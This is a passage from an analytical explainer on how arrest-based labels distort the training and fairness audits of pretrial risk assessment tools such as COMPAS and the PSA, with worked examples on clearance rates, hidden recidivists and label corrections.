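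Pollanen proves that, under these assumptions, the flag's precision (the share of flagged people who have a violent re-arrest) is lower in the heavily policed group at any given cut-off. Even with the best cut-off chosen for each group, precision in the heavily policed group can't exceed the other group's. For high enough cut-offs, the ratio between the groups' rates of false flags also grows exponentially with the number of markers the tool counts.

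In Pollanen's example, each group has ten markers and a violent re-arrest rate of 3%. People without a violent re-arrest have each marker 15% of the time in the lightly policed group and 35% of the time in the heavily policed group. The example allows some correlation between markers.

| Per 10,000 defendants | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Violent re-arrests | 300 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 187 | 187 |
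| False flags | 107 | 1,436 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

The sixfold gap in precision is only illustrative. In the lightly policed group, people with a violent re-arrest are about 57 times as likely to be flagged as people without one. Pollanen puts this ratio at about 2 to 6 for current tools, so their flags would be much less precise than 64%, even where policing is light.

The assumption about people who will have a violent re-arrest is also doubtful, because heavy policing should add markers to their records too. When Pollanen raised their chance of having each marker from 68% to 75% in the heavily policed group, the gap in precision narrowed from about sixfold to fivefold. Even if all 300 of them were flagged, precision at the same cut-off would be only 17% because the false flags would remain, though a higher cut-off might improve it.

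If police clear more past crimes in one place, the people who committed them get more markers, whether or not they will offend again. These extra markers can be useful evidence, unlike markers from searches that target people who pose little risk. The theorem therefore supports the narrower claim that extra markers make a flag less precise when they accumulate mainly on people who won't re-offend.

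### When clearance changes after training

Clearance rates can change quickly, as when Philadelphia's rate for homicide nearly doubled. Suppose q for all crimes in a city doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while released defendants still commit an average of one crime each. The share who re-offend stays at 63%, but the share labelled 1 rises from 18% to 33%. A tool trained on the old labels would still predict 18%, so it would look badly miscalibrated, and a court might conclude that defendants had become more dangerous.

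Retraining the tool immediately would solve the problem only for a while, because the meaning of a criminal record changes more slowly than the chance of a new arrest. Suppose q in D's neighbourhood rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and stays there. The table shows the average over time for people there with one arrest in the previous five years.

| When the court scores them | Expected crimes next year | Expected arrests next year |
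|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Just after the rise | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Five years later | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Just after clearance rates rise, expected arrests double, because police solve more new crimes but people's records still come from years of low clearance. Five years later, a person with the same record has probably committed fewer crimes, and expected arrests have fallen by about a third. A tool retrained just after the rise would by then predict too many arrests. The adjustment could take longer for the PSA, which limits how far back it counts missed court dates but not convictions.

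Clearance can also rise for some crimes and not others. If police solved more robberies but no more thefts, robbers would become more likely to get a label of 1 relative to thieves. Raising everyone's predicted risk would not correct how the tool ranks people, because, as Pollanen shows, rescaling scores doesn't improve a tool's ability to separate people who will have the outcome from people who won't.

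Drift can also go unnoticed when the label rate stays the same. Clearance rates have recently risen nationally while crime has fallen. If q doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 and defendants' average number of crimes halved from 1 to 0.5, the label rate would stay at 18%. The tool would look as well calibrated as before, although the true re-offence rate had fallen from 63% to 39%.

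## What audits against arrest records miss

Auditors commonly use four measures to check a risk tool's accuracy and fairness. Each compares the tool's scores with an outcome:

- Calibration: people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group.
- Precision: the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- True positive rate: the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged.
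- False positive rate: the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White defendants in Broward County. Its developer, Northpointe, and other critics replied that COMPAS was about equally precise and well calibrated for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect tool can't meet both standards when the groups' outcome rates differ.

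Both sides used recorded new offences as the outcome. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, warn that a tool can look fair as a predictor of arrest but be unfair as a predictor of crime. The reverse can also happen.

### A fair tool that fails its audit

Suppose two groups of 1,000 released defendants each contain 400 people who re-offend. In each group, a tool flags 300 of the re-offenders and 150 other people, so its error rates are the same in both. Police arrest 25% of re-offenders in the low-arrest group and 50% in the high-arrest group, and within each group the rate is the same for flagged and unflagged re-offenders. They arrest nobody who did not re-offend.

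In the low-arrest group, 75 of the 450 flagged people have a label of 1, so precision appears to be 17%. The other 375 look like false alarms, although 225 of them re-offended. The group has 900 people with a label of 0, so the false positive rate appears to be 42% (375 of 900).

| | Truth in both groups | Low-arrest group's labels | High-arrest group's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 40% | 10% | 20% |
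| Precision | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 42% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The tool meets every fairness standard in the COMPAS dispute at once when it is measured against crimes committed. The standards conflict only when it is measured against arrests, because the two groups have different rates of arrest in the labels.

The recorded precision is the true precision multiplied by the chance of arrest, so it halves when that chance halves. The recorded false positive rate is too high because a third of the people labeled 0 in the low-arrest group did re-offend, and the tool flagged most of them. The audit counts those correct flags as errors, which makes the tool look harsher than it is.

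The true positive rate is correct here because police are equally likely to arrest flagged and unflagged re-offenders. That may not be true in practice, since flagged people tend to have longer records and police may know them better. If police in the low-arrest group arrested 30% of the flagged re-offenders and 10% of the unflagged ones, they would still arrest 25% overall, but the recorded true positive rate would be 90%.

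### Repairing a tool that isn't broken

Across both groups, police arrest 25% of the flagged people, so a tool trained on these labels would predict a 25% chance of arrest for all of them. An auditor would find that the arrest rate is actually 17% in the low-arrest group and 33% in the high-arrest group. The obvious repair is to recalibrate the predictions to match those rates.

If the court supervised anyone with a predicted chance of at least 20%, it would supervise all 900 flagged people before the repair. Afterwards, it would supervise nobody in the low-arrest group, leaving 300 people who will re-offend unsupervised. It would still supervise flagged people in the high-arrest group, although they are no more likely to commit a crime than the flagged people it stopped supervising.

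An auditor would find it even harder to equalise precision. A perfect tool that flagged only the 400 re-offenders would have a recorded precision of 25% in the low-arrest group, still below the 33% in the high-arrest group. The auditor could equalise the two only by making the tool worse in the high-arrest group.

Equalising the recorded false positive rates would do less damage. If the auditor removed flags at random in the low-arrest group, they would have to remove 45, about 30 of them from re-offenders. The tool would then flag about 68% of re-offenders in that group and 75% in the other, a real difference that did not exist before the change.

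### How few missing arrests it takes

Real auditors don't know how many re-offenders the labels miss, or what scores those people had. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova worked out what an audit can still establish. Their main model assumes that everyone with a new arrest really re-offended, so the only wrong labels are 0s given to people who re-offended. They call these people "hidden recidivists" and write α for their share of the group. In the low-arrest group above, α is 0.3, because 300 of the 1,000 people re-offended and weren't arrested.

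For a given α, the extremes occur when the tool flagged all of the hidden recidivists or none of them. For precision, this gives:

recorded precision ≤ true precision ≤ (flagged people with a new arrest + hidden recidivists) ÷ flagged people

In the low-arrest group, the upper bound is (75 + 300) ÷ 450, or 83%. The same reasoning gives bounds for the other measures.

| Low-arrest group | Recorded | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Truth |
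|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 17% | 17% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 13% | 63% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 19% | 94% | 75% |

Even an auditor who somehow knew that exactly 300 re-offenders were missing couldn't tell whether this tool was good or bad.

The researchers then applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data. For simplicity, they assumed that the labels capture every re-offence by Black defendants and miss some by White defendants. If α is 0.12 for White defendants, both groups have the same re-offence rate. At that point, the gaps in error rates widened for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists across scores, even though differing re-offence rates were supposed to explain those gaps.

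COMPAS's AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy from the last section, was about 0.69 for both races. With an α of 0.05, the true AUC for White defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76. With an α of 0.12, the range widens to between 0.51, barely better than chance, and 0.84.

The finding that COMPAS is well calibrated is even more fragile. COMPAS could fail one standard test if 4% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, depending on how they had scored, and at 7% it would fail in every case. Another test compares the races at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS passes it comfortably on the recorded data, but 20 hidden recidivists would make it fail if they all had a score of 8. With a limit on how many could share a score, it would take 30.

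These are worst cases, and real hidden recidivists are unlikely to cluster so neatly. COMPAS still passed when the researchers assumed that all re-offenders of the same race had the same chance of escaping arrest. But that chance is hard to estimate from arrest data. For White re-offenders, one method gave an estimate of 12% to 18%, and another gave about 55%. The analysis shows that passing an audit against arrests is weak evidence that COMPAS is calibrated for crime, though it doesn't prove that COMPAS is miscalibrated.

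Label errors can also make a calibrated tool look biased. A tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. The records captured 13,552 White re-offenders. If they missed another 1,001, or 6.9% of all White re-offenders, the tool could have been well calibrated. In that case, lowering White offenders' scores to fix the apparent bias would have been a mistake and would have widened the racial gap in scores.

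The direction of these results depends on whose crimes the labels miss. Hidden recidivists among Black defendants would push the results the other way, and the method allows for them in both groups. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, reproduced the COMPAS bounds by computer and showed that they change with the assumptions. For example, if a re-offender's chance of escaping arrest doesn't depend on anything else about them, auditors can recover the true positive rate exactly, as in the worked audit.

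Fawkes and colleagues also tested models on 14 datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. Comparisons of precision were the most sensitive to errors in the data, and comparisons of the share of people flagged were the least. Wrong labels can't change the share of people a tool flags, but that share doesn't show whether the tool flagged the right people.

### Adding the missing crimes in Harris County

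A sensitivity analysis shows how missing arrests could affect an audit, but it doesn't estimate how many are missing. Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate that number in the Harris County study described in the last section. The court records identify individuals, so the researchers could reconstruct people's criminal histories from 1992 to 2012. They tested the PSA's new-arrest and violent-arrest scales, the VPRAI, and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3), a British tool.

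Their starting point for each type of crime and each group by race, sex and age was simple:

estimated crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

If a group had 100 arrests for an offence and 5% of such offences led to an arrest, its members would have committed 2,000 of them, including 1,900 that never led to an arrest. People with no record committed some of those offences, so the researchers tried assigning different shares of the total to the people in their data.

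One study compared Black and White people of the same sex and age band, matching them first on arrests and then on estimated crimes. Suppose police make an arrest for 20% of Black people's crimes and 10% of White people's. If a Black person and a White person each had four arrests, the Black person would have committed about 20 crimes and the White person about 40. A tool that relied on arrests would score them alike, and an audit that matched people on arrests would find nothing wrong. But if both had committed 20 crimes, the Black person would have about four arrests and the White person about two, so the tool would give the Black person a higher score.

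The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded White people's, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The gaps grew from 0.5–2.8 percentage points to about 4.5–11. The largest gap, for the VPRAI, is about half a point on a five-point range. The gap in the PSA's new-arrest score grew most for men, by 7 to 8 percentage points. For women under 30 it grew by 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

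The Black–White gaps changed little when the researchers varied how they distributed the missing crimes. Results for Hispanic people were much less stable. The victim survey had too little data on Hispanic offenders, so for crimes with victims the researchers had to apply White arrest rates to them, which would hide any real difference between the two groups' rates.

The most important input was the difference in arrest rates between Black and White people. When the researchers multiplied Black arrest rates by five, the gap in the PSA's new-arrest score doubled to 14 points. They tried only larger disparities because they reasoned that smaller ones wouldn't increase harm to Black people. Their tests therefore don't show what would happen in a place like Memphis or Detroit, where clearance rates are low and many crimes by Black offenders go unsolved.

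In *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, an earlier version of the work, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues estimated that among people with the same low PSA score, Black people had committed fewer crimes on average. The result for people with high scores was less clear because it depended on how closely the researchers assumed that arrests tracked crime. Courts are most likely to detain or closely supervise high scorers, so this uncertainty affects the most consequential decisions.

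### Why the surveys and police records disagree

The Harris County estimates imply that a larger share of Black people's crimes lead to arrest. The 16-state study by Fogliato and colleagues, which counts different things, found the opposite for recorded robberies and assaults.

Much of the difference comes from drug offences and drunk driving, which only the Harris County estimates include. For those offences, Zilka and colleagues estimate that police arrested Black men over 30 about 2.5 times as often as White men of the same age. Drug arrests can also affect the PSA's violence score, because any earlier conviction or pending charge adds a point, so the growth of the gap in that score doesn't show that police over-record Black people's violence.

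The studies also cover different sets of crimes. The 16-state study starts with crimes in police files, whereas the victim survey includes unreported crimes. Suppose Black offenders and White offenders each commit a total of 100 assaults. Victims report 60 of those by Black offenders, and police make arrests in half, or 30. Victims report 40 of those by White offenders, and police make arrests in 60%, or 24. Black offenders have the lower arrest rate in police files (50% against 60%) but the higher rate for all assaults (30% against 24%), which is the relevant rate for risk tools.

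The victim survey also depends on victims knowing whether police made an arrest, and some won't know. Its arrest rates are national, and the 16 states don't include Texas, so neither source gives the rates an auditor in Harris County would need.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If arrest labels exaggerate Black defendants' risk, making a tool fairer might not make it worse at predicting crime. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, and Warut Khern-am-nuai, an information systems researcher, make this argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They are answering critics who say that fairness constraints, rules that force a tool's results to be similar across groups, make predictions less accurate and so put the public at risk.

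Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics measure accuracy against arrests, whereas courts care about crime, especially violent crime. They argue that a constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the racial bias in arrests. They acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

This reasoning works in some cases. In the worked audit, a tool that learned each defendant's group would rate the high-arrest group as twice as risky. Demographic parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, would remove this difference, which exists only in the labels.

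The paper's experiment supports its argument less well. It compares a standard model with one constrained to satisfy demographic parity, using a follow-up dataset that records new offences within two years. The results cover 1,244 people, of whom 441 had a new offence on record.

| | Standard model | Under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 300 | 23 |
| With a new offence on record | 210 | 20 |
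| Without one | 90 | 3 |

The constrained model treats the groups almost equally because it rates nearly everyone as low risk. Compared with the standard model, it makes 190 fewer correct high-risk ratings and avoids 87 apparent false alarms. Accounting for re-offenders who were never arrested would not make it the more accurate model, since any among those 87 would count in the standard model's favor. The constrained model would be more accurate only if at least 52 of the 190 people had committed no new crime.

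Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could answer that many of the 190 people may have committed only minor offences, which matter less to public safety. That is a better argument, but it is about which crimes the label should count, and it would apply even if arrests had no racial bias.

They also tested equalised odds, a constraint that requires equal true positive and false positive rates. The share of correct ratings fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%. This fits their point, taken from earlier research, that a task usually has several equally accurate models, some with smaller racial gaps. However, similarly accurate models can make different mistakes. The constrained model made 39 apparent false alarms instead of 141, but it missed 261 recorded re-offenders instead of 151. Which model is better depends on how much a court values avoiding each kind of mistake.

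Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found more favourable evidence for fairness constraints. They compared four ways of producing COMPAS-style ratings, two of which used methods designed to equalise error rates. Those two could have equal error rates for actual re-offending if more than about 8% of White defendants were re-offenders whom the labels missed, while the other two could not even if that figure were 20%. This result again depends on the assumption that the labels miss only White re-offenders.

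The case for demographic parity is strongest if Black and White defendants re-offend at the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. The victim survey provides such evidence for violence. In 2018, victims described 29% of nonfatal violent offenders as Black, roughly twice the Black share of the population. Their article cites research that adjusts for poverty, neighbourhood crime and policing. Those adjustments address why the rates differ, but a risk tool's accuracy depends on the rates themselves.

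The survey doesn't settle the question for pretrial tools either, because it covers offenders in general, while a tool scores only people police have already arrested. Black and White defendants could re-offend at similar rates even if the rates in the wider population differ, and nobody has measured this directly.

The size of the bias in arrests is just as uncertain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that COMPAS gave Black people scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and they suggest bias in arrests as the likely cause. But the gap could also reflect differences between people that are missing from the data. For drug offences, there is good independent evidence that police arrest Black people more often per user. For violence, the estimates described earlier range from about 30% more arrests per Black offender, counting unreported crimes, to about 30% fewer for recorded aggravated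 assaults.

When arrest labels understate the difference between groups, a fairness constraint can make the error worse. Suppose 50% of one group re-offend and police arrest 40% of those people, while 30% of another group re-offend and police arrest half of them. The labels give re-offense rates of 20% and 15%, a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 20. Demographic parity would remove the remaining difference between the groups' scores, taking them further from the true gap. A court might still choose parity because it doesn't want one group to bear more of the burden of detention, but it couldn't claim that parity improved its predictions of crime.

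### When the court detains some of the people it flags

So far, every defendant in the worked audit has been released. But courts detain some defendants, and an audit has no labels for them. This selective labels problem can distort the one measure that the missing arrests did not.

Suppose the tool and the arrest rates stay the same, but the court detains 300 of the 450 flagged people in the low-arrest group, chosen at random, and nobody in the high-arrest group. The 150 flagged people released in the low-arrest group then consist of 100 re-offenders and 50 others.

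| | Truth if everyone is released | Low-arrest group's labels | High-arrest group's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 19% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The tool now seems to miss half of the re-offenders in the low-arrest group, because the court has detained most of those the tool correctly flagged. The false positive rate, which appeared higher for the low-arrest group before the detentions, now appears higher for the high-arrest group. Two auditors could therefore find opposite biases in the same tool, depending on whom the court had released.

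Real judges detain people selectively. They may know things that aren't in the data, such as a threat the defendant made in court, and release the flagged people who seem safest. If only 40% of those released would re-offend, compared with 67% of all flagged people, the tool's recorded precision would fall to 10% in the low-arrest group. An auditor couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from judges' choices and how much from unsolved crimes.

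Fawkes and colleagues tested the two problems together on a census dataset about income. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, a model designed to have equal error rates could, in the worst case, be as unfair as the measure allows. Pretrial labels could easily contain more errors than that. For New Mexico's lowest-risk defendants, the earlier estimates imply that about 7% would have a wrong label if police caught half of all re-offences, and far more if they caught fewer.

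Release conditions can also change the arrest labels used in an audit. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank whose interest rates affect whether borrowers repay. Similarly, ordering flagged defendants to report to an officer or wear an ankle monitor may affect whether they are arrested. If supervision prevents crimes, the tool will seem to have overestimated those defendants' risk. If it only makes them easier to catch, they will get more labels of 1 for the same behaviour, and the tool will look more precise than it is.

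## Correcting or replacing arrest labels

The simplest way to allow for missing arrests is to give each recorded arrest more weight. If q is 0.25, police make an arrest for one crime in four. Ten arrests then imply about forty crimes, but the weighting doesn't identify who committed the other thirty.

Suppose ten of 100 released defendants are arrested once each, and 25% of crimes lead to an arrest. The group then committed an estimated 40 crimes. The share who re-offended could be 10%, if the ten arrested people committed all 40 crimes, or 40%, if thirty other defendants committed one each. The estimate of 40 is also rough, because with only ten arrests, anything from about 20 to 70 crimes would be plausible.

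Zilka and colleagues, who used this kind of weighting in Harris County, call it essentially impossible to assign the missing crimes to individuals. They knew of no public data that could show how much a person's past arrests should count in that assignment.

Weighting also requires an accurate q, and it is least reliable for crimes with a low q, which need the largest correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, warn that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate is close to zero. The earlier estimate of q for aggravated assault was about 35%, so 100 arrests would represent 286 crimes. If the real figure were 32%, they would represent 313. For rape, the estimate was about 6%, so 100 arrests would represent about 1,700 crimes, or twice as many if the real figure were 3%.

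False 1s get the same extra weight. At a q of 0.25, one wrongful arrest counts as four crimes.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem in medicine, where a patient with no recorded diagnosis of diabetes may still have the disease. Learning from positive and unlabelled data treats every recorded case as a true positive and everyone else as unknown. Applied to arrest labels, this method would assume that everyone who was rearrested had re-offended, and would leave open whether the others had.

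The basic equation is:

chance of a label of 1 = chance of re-offending × e

Here e, the labelling propensity, is the chance that someone who re-offends is labelled 1. It differs from q because a person who commits several crimes has several chances of being caught. In the Poisson model used earlier, with q = 0.25, e is 35% for people who average one crime and 72% for people who average five.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that most methods assume every positive case has the same chance, e, of being labeled, which researchers call "selected completely at random". Here, that means everyone who re-offends is equally likely to be arrested for it. If the assumption holds, a model trained on the arrest labels ranks people correctly, and dividing its predictions by e gives each person's actual chance of re-offending.

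Dividing label rates by a single value of e doesn't correct them when e differs between groups, as it did in the last section's audit. In each group, 40% re-offended, but police arrested 25% of re-offenders in one and 50% in the other, so the label rates were 10% and 20%. Dividing both by 37.5%, the overall arrest rate for re-offenders, gives 27% and 53%, so the high-arrest group still looks twice as risky. Dividing each rate by its own group's e gives the correct 40% for both, but the auditor has to know both values.

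A weaker assumption is enough for ranking. Bekker and Davis show that the ranking is still correct if e depends only on a person's chance of being a positive case and rises with it. This could be roughly true within one neighbourhood, where frequent offenders have more chances of being caught. The assumption fails between neighbourhoods with different values of q, because two people with the same chance of re-offending would have different values of e.

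Researchers can't separate e from the chance of re-offending using the labels alone because, as *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) explains, the labels depend only on the two multiplied together. For example, a re-offence rate of 40% with an e of 25% gives the same 10% label rate as a re-offence rate of 20% with an e of 50%.

The researchers tested ways around this problem on simulated data for 4,000 people, half of whom had a medical condition. Two features affected who had the condition, and two others affected how soon doctors diagnosed it. When the researchers specified which features affected diagnosis, one method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true outcomes. When they had the same method use every feature to model both the condition and its diagnosis, it failed completely.

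For pretrial tools, researchers would need to know which features affect the chance of arrest. Some of the most important, such as whether a witness will talk or a camera was working, aren't in a defendant's file. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states that if labelling depends on variables missing from the data, modelling is impossible until researchers obtain them.

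Imperfect corrections can still help. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) found that allowing for selective labelling improved their models even when they didn't know how the labelling worked. Wang and colleagues added estimated weights to four existing methods. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 8 percentage points on images of handwritten digits, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points on Alzheimer's data. They could measure these gains because they had the true labels. A court that weighted its arrest labels wouldn't have the true labels, so it couldn't tell whether the correction had helped.

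If medical researchers follow patients for long enough, they can use diagnosis dates to see when new diagnoses stop, and treat those who are still undiagnosed as healthy. Waiting works less well with crime, because a missed illness may become obvious later but detectives may never reopen a robbery case. The pretrial period is also short, which limits how long researchers can wait.

### Choosing a range for q

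An auditor who doesn't know q can repeat the analysis with several values and report which conclusions change. Fogliato and colleagues did a form of this when they calculated bounds for COMPAS.

An auditor could estimate the top of the range by multiplying local reporting rates by local arrest rates for each type of crime, as described earlier. This estimate will usually be too high.

Surveys that ask people about their own crimes give much lower estimates of arrests per crime. *Criminal Careers of Serious Delinquents in Two Cities* (Brame, Fagan and colleagues, 2004) cites an estimate of two arrests per 100 self-reported robberies, rapes and aggravated assaults, compared with the 35% for aggravated assault that comes from police records and the victim survey. Part of the gap probably reflects different people and different acts, since a young person may report a fight that nobody else would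 call an aggravated assault. That makes 2% a doubtful choice for adult defendants, but the gap suggests that an auditor should also test values further from the police figures.

Some conclusions hold across a wide range of values for q. In New Mexico, about 8% of defendants in the lowest risk category had a new arrest or charge, compared with about 40% in the highest. If q were the same in both categories, the Poisson model implies that defendants in the highest committed about six times as many crimes per person, whatever the value of q. For defendants in both categories to have offended at the same rate, q would have to be about six times as high in the highest category.

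A gap that large is possible, since aggravated assault and rape differ by about that much, but it would be surprising between two broad mixes of defendants, so the order of the top and bottom categories is fairly certain. Adjacent categories have more similar label rates, so a much smaller difference in q could reverse them. The re-offence rates themselves are much less certain. As calculated earlier, the lowest category's rate could be 15% or 57%, depending on q.

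### Convictions and charges

A developer could use convictions instead of arrests, which should remove some false 1s. But a conviction requires everything an arrest does, plus action by a prosecutor and a court. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, write that about 90% of cases end in a plea bargain, and that the agreed offence often has little to do with what the person did. They also see no reason to assume that race plays no part in the bargaining.

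Past arrests reportedly predict new arrests better than past convictions do. This is weaker support for using arrest data than it may seem, because any bias in who gets arrested would affect both the past arrests and the new ones.

In the cohort studied in *Childhood Predictors and Adult Life Success of Adolescent Delinquency Abstainers*, 356 boys either admitted to delinquency or had a conviction by the age of 18. Of these, 239 (67%) had no conviction, so a conviction label would count them as successes. The label would still carry some information, because the convicted boys reported an average of 38 delinquent acts, compared with 8 for the others.

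Charges depend on fewer decisions than convictions do, but an officer or prosecutor must still decide to bring them. *Youth recidivism* notes that few researchers have examined how young people's delinquent behaviour relates to their official records.

### Narrower outcomes

Another option is to count only some arrests. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) says there is no easy solution to label bias, but mentions arrests for violent offences as an outcome researchers believe is less prone to error. Which arrests are counted can change who looks risky. Berk and Elzarka's data cover 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area between 2007 and 2015. The table shows how many were arrested again after release.

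| New arrest | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 42% | 44% |
| Non-violent | 35% | 32% |
| Violent | 7% | 11% |

Black and White people have almost the same arrest rate when the label counts any arrest. When it counts only violent arrests, Black people's rate is more than 50% higher, and when it counts only non-violent arrests, White people's rate is slightly higher. The developer's choice of label therefore affects how large a racial gap the tool will learn. These figures can't show which label is closest to the truth.

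A still narrower label could count only violence between partners. Police rarely have to work out who the suspect is in these cases, so differences in detective work should matter less. But arrests would still be missing for other reasons. Brame and colleagues note that victims are less likely to report offences by friends and intimates, and arrest laws for partner violence differ between states.

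Using missed court dates as the label avoids the problem of detection, because the court knows when someone doesn't appear. The PSA already scores the risk of missing court separately. But the label is ambiguous, because a missed date can mean that someone fled, forgot or couldn't get a lift. It is a good label only for predicting attendance, since it can't show whether a defendant will hurt anyone.

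### Asking people about their own crimes

Of the alternatives here, only self-reports could reveal a crime that nobody else has linked to the offender. The Pathways to Desistance study, described by Brame and colleagues, recruited 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom courts had found guilty of serious offences. Interviewers asked them about offences such as burglary, car theft and drug sales in the previous year, and the researchers also had their arrest records.

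Such comparisons can show how many people arrest records miss. In a study of young people in Seattle, only 3.4% of self-reported offences led to a court referral, although 36.6% of self-reported offenders had been referred. In the National Youth Survey, researchers classed some people as career offenders based on their own answers. Arrest records identified only 2% of them as career offenders.

Self-reports have errors too. People forget crimes, especially if they commit many or drink heavily, and some lie. More than a quarter of those invited to join the National Youth Survey refused, and others dropped out later. In the Pathways study, young people's accounts of their arrests agreed only moderately with official records over seven years. Agreement was similar across racial groups, which is reassuring, but the comparison covered arrests, not crimes that police never solved.

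Courts couldn't rely on defendants to report what they had done since release. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out that people have a strong incentive to avoid a high-risk rating, and that COMPAS already checks its questionnaires for signs of lying. A defendant would have even more reason to hide an unsolved robbery from the court.

A confidential research survey would be more promising. Researchers could interview a sample of released defendants, compare their answers with arrest records, and estimate e for different offences and areas. They could then correct predictions for everyone else without learning who committed each crime. Zilka and colleagues recommend collecting long-term data on both offending and arrests for a similar reason. The survey estimates would still be wrong if some groups were more willing than others to admit offences.

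Victim surveys can help estimate q for a large group, but they can't correct any individual's label, and their samples are often too small to estimate q for a single city.

### Fitting tools locally and reporting clearance

Developers can also fit or adjust a tool using local cases. This should improve its predictions of arrest, but it can build local clearance rates into the scores. In the earlier example based on Memphis and Nashville, a locally fitted tool would predict arrests for 23% of defendants in Memphis and 42% in Nashville, although 63% re-offended in each city. A state that detained everyone above the same predicted risk would treat Nashville's defendants more harshly because police there solve more crimes.

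Fitting a tool separately in each city avoids comparing arrest labels across cities with different clearance rates, but differences between neighbourhoods can still affect the labels, even if the tool leaves location out. Small counties also have too few cases to estimate rates precisely. If 10 of 200 released defendants are arrested for a violent offence, the observed rate is 5%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%.

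A more modest reform is to publish clearance information with every validation study. Zilka and colleagues recommend that evaluators use areas small enough to assess local enforcement, including differences in arrest rates between neighbourhoods and groups. They also suggest that developers discount arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest may vary widely between groups.

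For each area and type of crime, a useful report would give:

- the number of recorded crimes and the share that ended in an arrest, with exceptional clearances listed separately
- an estimate of how many crimes victims report
- the usual time from crime to arrest
- the tool's results under a low and a high value of q

Suppose a report showed that a tool's violent-arrest score was well calibrated in two districts, but that police made arrests in 20% of recorded robberies in one and 40% in the other. Readers would know that equal arrest rates might hide unequal robbery rates, but they couldn't calculate the exact difference, because some defendants commit crimes in other districts and many commit other types of crime.

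Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* set out ten requirements for jurisdictions to address before using the tools further, and called them largely unfulfilled. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), an influential study of fairness in these tools, warned that analyses like its own could mislead if some groups of offenders are caught more often than others. Clearance figures would make this concern easier to check.

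### A risk of arrest or a risk of crime?

If nobody can fully correct the labels, a court could keep the tool and describe its output accurately. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) notes that COMPAS is said to measure the risk of recidivism, but its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." The PSA's current name for its outcome, "new criminal arrest," is clearer.

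Calling the scores predictions of arrest is worthwhile because anyone can test such predictions against records. But accurate names don't solve the legal problem, because judges who detain people to protect the public need to know the risk of crime and may treat an arrest score as if it measured that risk.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that fairness constraints can remove distortions in arrest data. But it also says that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. If that is right, a court can't know how much to correct a risk score.

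The law professor Sandra Mayson makes this objection in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). She argues that predictions reflect past data, and that adjusting them without knowing real offending rates makes them reflect neither the data nor "any demonstrable reality". Her argument is strongest against corrections that aim for a chosen result, such as equal scores. A correction based on a good local estimate of q would have some evidence behind it, even if the estimate was uncertain.

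Berk and Elzarka train their algorithm only on White people's cases and then apply it to everyone, with further adjustments because Black and White people's records differ. They take this more pragmatic approach whether or not the claims of racial bias are true, because they want a tool that enough people can accept.

This stops the algorithm from learning a separate pattern from Black people's arrest labels, but it doesn't correct the criminal records it uses as inputs. If one group's crimes are more likely to lead to arrest, the algorithm will still treat equal arrest records alike.

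### Mayson's case for refusing some predictions

Mayson's own proposal is more radical. She argues that if the risk that matters is serious crime, and no data fairly represent how often different people commit it, courts have no basis for predicting it. In her view, they should not predict "any arrest" instead just because it is easier to measure, and they can't justify detaining someone based on a risk they can't measure without racial distortion.

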